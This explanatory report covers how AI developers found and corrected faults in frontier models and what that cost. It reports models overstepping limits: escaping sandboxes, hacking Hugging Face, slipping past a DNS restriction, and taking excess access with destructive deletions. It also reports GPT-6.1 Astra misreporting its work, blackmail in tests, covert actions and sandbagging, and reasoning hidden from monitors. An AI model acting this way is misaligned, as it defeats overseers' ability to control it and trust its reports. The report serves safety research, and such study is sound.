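For the earlier error, the same check would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of catching it. An automated version would change only the reasoning in a sample of rollouts and test whether the reward changed. Redwood guesses that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable process for screening new training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits that this is speculation, since it can't see inside the company. Even if the guess is ten times too low, prevention would have cost far less than repeating an RL run at a frontier developer.

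Anthropic screens training tasks before a run, and it found and fixed numerous faulty ones before training Mythos Preview. It also monitors the rollouts during RL. In a test on realistic examples of reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick), part of this monitoring flagged about 90 percent of the tricks often enough to count as a severe problem. It was less reliable when the model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. These checks mainly target bad behavior by the model. They may miss a developer's mistake, such as giving the grader text it should not see, because the model's behavior may look normal.

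Redwood also said that Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview doesn't rely heavily on the chain of thought, and that for now the accidents mainly give somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that are not yet very dangerous. A contributor identified as Ryan guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models, but that these accidents are not the main cause. He thinks training on the final answers probably also affects the reasoning, because the model doesn't distinguish strongly between the two.

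### OpenAI's tests and their limits

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the grading. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when graders are given that reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found that this had happened in several of them too. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5 percent of rollouts.

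OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can judge the model's conduct from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, the version meant for quick replies, and found the score unchanged, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately exposed reasoning to graders and found no change in the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

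Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too narrow for these tests to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning will sometimes disagree just because their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree 3 percent of the time, the comparison could easily miss an effect of the reasoning on 1 percent of scores.

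Redwood gives an example of damage that would escape both tests. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power for itself in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That is 1.5 percent of 0.1 percent, or 15 rollouts in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning on everything else stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood considers this general kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of about 3 percent. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that the example was improbable, but couldn't share their reasons. Even in this scenario, Redwood expects that the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to cause harm, but researchers would lose early evidence that the model had such a goal.

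Whether 15 rollouts in a million is enough to teach a model anything depends on how many million there were. OpenAI withheld the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls this the most important fact missing from the disclosure. The reviewer supposes that the run might have involved 10 trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the score in 1 percent of the affected rollouts, then the distorted rewards would cover

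10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

which may be more RL than most published experiments on this question have used in total. OpenAI's own experiments partly answer the objection, since they applied more pressure than the released models received. But they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to drop rare admissions faster than it changes its general tone.

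OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. Redwood says in its review that, with those answers, the post looks reasonable to someone who assumes good faith but would not be at all convincing to someone who suspects OpenAI of selecting favorable evidence.

### Why the affected models stayed in service

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is reported to have replaced or withdrawn an affected model after these disclosures. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers and used it heavily internally. Opus 4.6 was still Anthropic's most capable public model, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic describes the error without mentioning any retraining to undo it. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant was for measurement, and Redwood doesn't describe it as a new version for users. OpenAI's reported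 remedy was the detection system, which should protect later runs.

Anthropic said that this and other errors in its processes did not "pose significant safety risks for a model at this capability level," but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. OpenAI relied on its finding that the exposure had probably done no substantial damage, and neither company's reason concerns cost.

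A deep correction would nevertheless have been unusually expensive for this fault. A corrective run normally scores the behavior that the developer wants to change, but here that behavior is what the model writes in its reasoning. Rewarding candid reasoning would still mean grading it, and the model might learn only to sound candid. It would be cleaner to return to a checkpoint from before the exposure and repeat the RL with repaired graders. Each update builds on the weights that earlier updates produced, so if the affected rollouts were spread through the run, the developer would have to repeat nearly all of it, rather than 8 percent or 1.5 percent.

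If GPT-5.4 Thinking generated 10 trillion tokens in training, as Redwood supposes, generating that many again would take about 19 million GPU-hours at R1-Zero's probable rate of 53 billion tokens in 101,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $38 million. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, because the token count is a guess and Thinking may differ from R1-Zero in size and efficiency. Even so, a cost on this scale could explain why OpenAI repeated Instant's training but not Thinking's, if Instant's run was much smaller. Redwood reports no reason for the choice, and OpenAI may also have decided that one rerun was enough or that another would take too long.

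There are at least three possible reasons, other than cost, why the developers left the models alone. The harm may have been small, as both developers argued. There was also no evidence of damage, so there was no test that a retrained model could pass and the old one would fail. The third reason is that OpenAI always had a newer model due soon. This applies less well to Anthropic, because Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, had the same fault.

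Anthropic's handling of other faults suggests that it would retrain a model when it thought the harm was serious. Staff trying out an early version of Mythos Preview saw it take more access than it should have, make destructive deletions and go beyond what they had asked. Anthropic corrected that same model instead of waiting for the next generation, adding several new RL environments to its training to draw out and penalize such behavior. Some environments started with the misconduct already in the transcript, so that the model learned to admit it and avoid making matters worse. Changes were easier to make because the model was unreleased and probably still in training.

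Anthropic attributes the delays it does explain to research. Its models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests that gave them a motive for it, and the company took several months to develop training data that reduced the behavior without simply copying the test. It has deliberately left its models' tendency toward whistleblowing uncorrected because it has not "invested in the level of root-cause analysis" that a principled fix would need. More spending on processors would not by itself have shortened either delay.

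## OpenAI's paused training runs and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic corrected Mythos Preview's destructive habits before releasing it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI responded to faults that appeared around its largest RL runs by stopping training twice, once for two weeks and once for eleven days. It then shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over such faults shortly before its planned release.

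### The August pause

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the response. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

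During the pause, OpenAI worked mostly on the systems around the model. It isolated the sandboxes more strictly, cut risky jobs off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all RL and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol line. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

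OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It isn't clear how far the large run had got before the pause, because the August post calls it "planned" while the September post says OpenAI "restarted" it. If it had barely begun, there was little training to repeat.

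OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which launched on September 3, and trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests and respect restrictions more reliably. One test imitated the July incident by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without its production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

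However, the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the result.

Not all of the improvement came from the weeks of delay. OpenAI credits long-running projects that changed everything from the pre-training data to the grading in RL. The change to the pre-training data required a new model, but OpenAI was building one anyway, so the timing isn't clear evidence of batching. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention retraining GPT-5.6 Sol. It says that the safeguards around OpenAI's released models at the time would probably have prevented the July breach.

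### The September pause

The second pause began less than a month after the large run restarted. On September 20, an agent that OpenAI had meant to work offline during a training run got around a restriction in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was an alert of the most serious kind, staff took much longer than the August rules allowed.

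OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 and explained the terms on October 23. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, and used these to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found no trivial route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

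The main condition for resuming was that frontier training have no internet access. Agents can still use browsers and other tools, but only on a stored collection of web pages, and can communicate only with agents they are authorized to contact. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," without specifying which safeguards would be sufficient.

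In a pilot review earlier in the year, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, had found further weaknesses, including a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two outside reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

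Offline training may make some corrections harder. Cursor began training on real sessions partly because its model could sometimes tell that a simulated environment was fake. If one of OpenAI's agents misbehaves only on live websites, the company will have to reproduce the conditions in its stored copy before it can train the behavior away. But OpenAI can reuse the stored pages for many runs, which spreads out the cost of building the collection.

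### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the training of unreleased models, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. It is unclear which environments Anthropic reopened, or whether it changed them first.

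Pausing only some training environments can cost less than pausing the whole run. A developer can set aside hacking and open-ended computer-use tasks, continue training on mathematics and documents, and return to the risky tasks later. In the ScaleRL experiments, the order of the mathematics problems had little effect on the model's performance ceiling, but a model might learn less from computer tasks if they all came at the end.

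### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped the release because of the model's behavior in internal tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for the permission it needed, tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal did not name.

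GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that had reached the internet on September 20, and OpenAI treated the two problems separately. It responded to the escape by changing the training environment. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was in its weights and persisted to the end of training, even though OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of alignment in August. The model may have come from the large run that restarted on August 28, since *Path to Astra* says the larger runs OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

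Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work to the user. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Here the trade-off was with persistence, because the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which is what users want from an agent that works alone for hours, but also less likely to stop at the limits of its authority.

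A simple reward calculation shows how RL could teach a model to press on without permission. Suppose pressing on earns 1 point in 40 percent of rollouts and stopping to ask earns nothing, so RL favors pressing on. If the grader catches half of the unauthorized steps, it must deduct more than 0.8 points each time before stopping scores better. But if it also penalizes some legitimate persistence, a deduction that large will teach the model to give up too early. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem when its reward taught it to ask questions instead of making risky edits. OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for GPT-6.1 Astra, so this is only one possible explanation.

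OpenAI intended to use the base model for further RL, so it did not have to abandon the pre-training. It otherwise continued its release schedule, and at about the same time it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after the news of the shelving and 47 days after training resumed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a more efficient model for complex professional work. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so users waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on the intended release date.

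It is unclear how OpenAI changed the training. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests, but these measures are external to the model and don't show that OpenAI removed the model's tendency to exceed its authority. The Bloomberg and InfoCity coverage doesn't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra on the two evaluations that the earlier model did badly on.

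The timing is consistent with either a cheap correction or an expensive one. OpenAI may have continued from GPT-6.1 Astra's last checkpoint with a short corrective run. It may instead have gone back to the base model and repeated the RL with different rewards, which would be fast for such a large job but possible. By the estimates given earlier, Grok 4's RL would have taken between 17 and 46 days on xAI's full cluster, although OpenAI would also have had to fit testing into the same seven weeks. Or GPT-6.2 Astra may have come from a separate run already under way in September.

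OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release a model then. Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. By that account, the wait ended with a better and cheaper model than the one in service, whether or not the fault had been fixed.

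### What waiting cost

A pause wastes little earlier training, because the run can resume from a checkpoint. The main losses are processor time that can't be used elsewhere, the work of making the environment safe, and the delay to the product.

OpenAI hasn't published the size of its RL cluster, so the processor loss can only be illustrated. If a run occupied 100,000 GPUs, a two-week pause would free

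100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million GPU-hours

worth $67 million at $2 an hour. If other work filled three quarters of that time, the loss would be $17 million. In August, OpenAI could use processors for smaller training runs, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving jobs to the new environments. The September pause was shorter but covered more kinds of work on its most capable models. Even then, OpenAI could in principle have used the processors for smaller models or for serving customers.

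OpenAI had to rebuild the environments more than the weights. It had to move each job to stricter sandboxes, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until it did. It will be able to reuse most of this work in later runs, but not all, because new tools and flaws will keep appearing.

A developer may also need to repeat some training after an escape. If the reward had reinforced the agent's route to the chatbot on September 20, OpenAI would have had to discard the updates made since then. Going back to a checkpoint from just before the incident would have lost roughly three hours of training, while the pause lasted 264 hours. But the tendency to look for a way out might have developed much earlier in the run, in which case OpenAI would have had to go back further or train against it directly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether it continued that run.

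If OpenAI returned to the base model in the strict sense, it kept the pre-training but gave up the RL that had made GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent. It could still have reused the tasks, the graders that worked and the evaluations that exposed the fault. The rollouts would be less safe to reuse as fine-tuning examples, because some might show the model exceeding its authority and being rewarded for it, much as OpenAI's old rollouts carried goblins into later models.

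In their reported explanations, the companies don't cite compute costs as a reason for the timing of the pauses or for the shelving. OpenAI does write that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but it accepted that cost as a result of its decision. Its stated reasons for waiting were security and evidence of good behavior. Cost could still have influenced how OpenAI corrected GPT-6.1 Astra; the company apparently hasn't described the correction. But if the batching argument is right, a developer with a very expensive run will put off fixing faults, and here OpenAI held up its most expensive run because of them.

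### Safety cases as a fixed cost

On September 28, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should precede frontier RL runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal calls for such an argument before the model exists. The argument would have to cover how the model might behave during training, whether its environment could contain it and whether staff could stop it in time.

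A safety case would affect the cost of a correction differently from monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If generating rollouts accounts for three quarters of a run's cost and OpenAI monitors all of it, the whole run costs 15 percent more, however long it is. By the square-root formula, that lengthens the best interval between corrections by only 7 percent. A safety case, by contrast, takes much of the same work for a short run as for a long one. If it costs F and the training costs C, then

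T* = √(2(F + C)/(hλ))

The table uses the same invented fault rates as before and an invented cost of $2 million per safety case.

| Training cost of the run | Best interval without a safety case | Best interval with one |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.6 months | 2.1 months |
| $20 million | 6.3 months | 6.6 months |
| $245 million | 22.1 months | 22.2 months |

The requirement barely affects the enormous runs it is meant for, but it more than triples the interval between small corrective runs. It could therefore cause the batching predicted in the original argument, even if the corrections themselves needed very little compute. A fault in a released model would also go on doing harm while staff wrote and reviewed the case.

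Whether this happens depends on which runs need a new case. *Frontier RL runs* might mean only the largest ones. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development in general and includes fine-tuning in its definition, so a rule that broad would also cover a short corrective run. A developer could reduce the burden by amending an existing case when the model, tools and environment had barely changed. If an amendment cost $200,000, the best interval for the smallest run in the table would be 27 days instead of 2.1 months.

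The formula also omits the main benefit of a safety case, which is preventing rare and very damaging events such as another July breach. It counts only ordinary faults that do harm at a steady rate. A developer could reasonably accept slower minor corrections in exchange for that protection. Delaying a small run designed to stop a model from exceeding its authority would make less sense, because the more dangerous version would stay in use.

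## How much training a behavioral fix takes

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it corrected GPT-6.1 Astra with a short run or by repeating the RL, so that case doesn't show how much training a fix takes. Published experiments are better evidence because the researchers report how much data or compute they used. In most of them, a fix took between a hundred and a few thousand examples. But most of the models were small, and none of the experiments removed a behavior that a model had learned in an RL run as large as Grok 4's.

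### Thirty-minute fixes for ten faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship program. The faults included deception, social bias, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and susceptibility to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document the model is processing).

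Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between its original score and a perfect score it had closed. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods relied on templates, public datasets and the target model's own responses.

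In the deception tests, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model named Canberra as Australia's capital when the question was neutral. It abandoned the answer when the user offered a $200 tip for a more welcome one, or when the text it had to continue already named Sydney. The best method trained it on 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Some of these came in pairs that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model had to learn to correct false statements and couldn't get by with contradicting everything. The method closed 82 percent of the gap. (Anthropic's summary of the study gives 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.)

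The typical amount of training data ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten faults, methods with more data scored no better than methods with less. The type of training mattered more, at least for sycophancy, where supervised fine-tuning alone closed at most 6 percent of the gap. Adding a term that made the model match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 percent, and an unrestricted search reached 26.4 percent, the best result for sycophancy.

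The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As the team points out, the comparison is unfair to the researchers because they couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts.

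Those attempts were cheap. At 30 minutes each, 150 of them take 75 GPU-hours, which cost $150 at $2 an hour, not counting testing. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them cost at most $960 over 48 hours. A single human idea could cost $1,200, or eight hours at the $150 an hour the team paid.

### Side effects and fixes that didn't transfer

The leading method for each fault also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The gains held up when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, a testing tool in which another AI invents a scenario and tries to draw out the fault over several turns of conversation.

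But the fixes had side effects. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten target models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the reward-hacking fix lowered grade-school mathematics scores by 10 points. The team checked for lost capability, but used samples so small that a method usually passed unless the drop exceeded 11 to 13 points. The study's original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, states in its results that the chosen methods preserve general capability. The revised version says they "largely" preserve it, which is closer to the data.

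The agents also found fixes that worked only on the test they were optimizing. One team worked with a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. When its method was tested on two other benchmarks, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and on average their methods had almost no effect on benchmarks the teams hadn't used. Some methods just taught the model to refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that the team rejected for excessive refusal closed 95 percent of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 43 percent. The worst of the rejected models answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

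A developer with only one test for a fault can, in half an hour, produce a fix that looks convincing but leaves the fault in place wherever the test doesn't check.

### Larger models and an unfinished Claude

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and scored ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and each agent had eight H100s:

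12 × 8 × 168 = 16,128 GPU-hours

or about $32,000 per model. On a ten-point scale, average harm fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. The best method for the larger model arrived 80 hours before the end of its week, so nearly half the search added nothing.

Reducing one kind of harm seldom made another much worse. The main trade-off was between safety and helpfulness. The team rejected 73 of the smaller model's checkpoints, 69 of them at least partly because they refused too many harmless requests. One rejected checkpoint scored more than twice as high on safety as the best acceptable one.

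The experiment closest to a frontier developer's situation used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had some supervised training related to alignment but lacked most of the alignment training that went into the released model. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, wrote the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a Petri test covering all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

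This is good evidence that a large model can learn better behavior from little data. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's alignment training, because the test covered only the ten faults the agent was working on. It also doesn't show how hard it would be to correct a finished model. The checkpoint was missing most of its alignment training, whereas a released model has learned any bad habits in spite of that training. The team also didn't test whether the fixes would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

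An earlier automated system gives some support to the results on small models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also used an agent to fine-tune models against specific faults, and reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

OpenAI researchers reversed a much broader fault, emergent misalignment, with even less data. A model with this fault learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in several fields. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

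The team took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each (140 in total, although the paper gives 120), the misalignment score was down to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous response. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, bringing the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. The repair took about 2 percent as many examples as the training that caused the misalignment.

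The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice probably suppressed the spread of misbehavior without removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

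GPT-4o may also have been unusually easy to repair. It had behaved well before a short fine-tune disrupted it, so the correct examples may only have had to restore behavior it had already learned. A model that picks up a habit over millions of rollouts might have no earlier good behavior to restore. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through RL, in OpenAI's o3-mini, but tested the repair only on the fine-tuned GPT-4o. They warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and that light fine-tuning may not fix others.

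Some attempts to prevent misalignment during training have also failed when training continued longer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier study that penalized the internal features associated with misalignment. By the second pass through the data, the model had become misaligned despite the penalty. The paper's own method, which completely blocks the relevant direction in the model's internal activity, still worked after a second pass. A developer that corrects a model and then resumes RL would therefore need to test for the fault again.

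### Training against covert behavior

A fault is harder to correct if the model might hide it. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

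Further adversarial testing still turned up misbehavior, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this and more common when they made them less aware, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the tests. More training of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because it could also make the models better at recognizing tests.

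### On-policy distillation

Most of these fixes used supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge V4's specialists, is another cheap way to change behavior. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains a simple version:

1. The student model writes a response, as it would in ordinary RL.
2. A teacher model reads the response in a single pass and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
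3. The training program scores each token by subtracting the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make high-scoring tokens likelier and low-scoring tokens less likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the score is ln(0.05) − ln(0.5), or about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 60 percent, the score is about +0.2.

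In one example, the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treats the question as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher's scores penalize the words that started the student on the arithmetic but not the wrong answer at the end, because the answer was predictable after that reasoning.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning (RL) with on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion parameters. Starting from the same checkpoint, RL raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 55.0 to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU-hours.

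Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this result with a similar model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the model's AIME score from 60 to 70 percent, using 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the student and teacher together. The lab estimates that fine-tuning on more of a teacher's written answers would have taken 9 times as much compute if those answers already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated. The lab didn't run RL itself. It used Qwen's figure and judged that RL would take about as much compute as the additional fine-tuning, so its estimate is less direct evidence about RL than Qwen's experiment.

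Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation takes little compute when a model already behaves the right way, but someone has to train that model first. A student also copies its teacher's faults, and it can hardly learn a behavior it never produces, because the teacher scores only what the student writes.

For many corrections, the developer already has a teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes three sources that developers now use:

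- DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learn from specialist versions, each trained further in one field. These are usually the same size as the student.
- GLM-5 learns from its own earlier checkpoints, which restores skills that it lost in later stages of RL.
- Composer 2.5 learns from itself, with a hint added to the teacher's copy of the conversation.

An earlier checkpoint makes a good teacher if the fault appeared late in training. If the model behaves correctly when given a reminder, the reminded model can be used as a teacher to train it to behave correctly without one. For example, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's goblin instruction might have served as a teacher, though OpenAI doesn't mention trying this.

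A behavioral fix can require little hardware. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a single machine with eight GPUs was enough to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to write shorter reasoning through on-policy distillation, with no reward for solving tasks and no loss of performance. Not every developer has adopted this method. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the developer of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, combined specialist models by fine-tuning on their written answers and then ran more RL.

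### The cost of one fix and of a full run

A made-up example shows how far apart a fix and a full run can be. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek's R1, on 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's original estimate of R1's RL, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 540,000 times the compute of the fix. The lower figure of 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which fits DeepSeek's later disclosure better, is still about 14,000 times as much. The gap in GPU-hours is wider than this lower figure implies, because RL uses processors less efficiently. At 25 percent utilization, the fix takes about 1.25 GPU-hours on an H100, while R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 GPU-hours.

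But this counts only the final run of a successful fix. The developer must also try and test other candidates. Suppose it tries 150, as the agents did for each fault, and tests each on 10,000 responses of 5,000 tokens. It then tests the best one on a million responses to check that nothing else has broken. The table assumes that the test responses are generated at 4 percent utilization, which was probably R1-Zero's rate.

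| Work included | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | R1-Zero's RL, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrective run | 1.25 | $2.50 | 81,000 |
| Testing one candidate | 26 | $52 | 3,900 |
| Training and testing 150 candidates | 4,100 | $8,200 | 25 |
| The same, plus the final test | 6,700 | $13,400 | 15 |

The fix, including the search and testing, takes about a fifteenth as much compute as the RL. Nearly all of that compute goes to testing, and the amount depends on the model's size and the number and length of the tests, not directly on how long the original RL ran.

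The developer could also spend less on the search. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different points in the rankings for two faults, and a mid-ranked method did about as well as the top-ranked one. Stopping the search early might therefore still yield a method nearly as good. A careless search could do harm, though, since one of the lowest-ranked deception methods left the model more deceptive than before training.

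With longer tasks, a fix could take more compute than R1-Zero's RL. If a fault appears only when an agent works for a million tokens, testing one candidate on 10,000 tasks takes about 5,200 GPU-hours, and testing 150 candidates takes 780,000, nearly eight times as much as R1-Zero's RL. A developer would have to test fewer candidates or find a shorter test that predicts the results of the longer one. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to slow work on alignment as models take on tasks that last for days. The compute needed for a fix may therefore rise along with the compute needed for RL, even if nobody repeats the RL, because longer tasks increase both.

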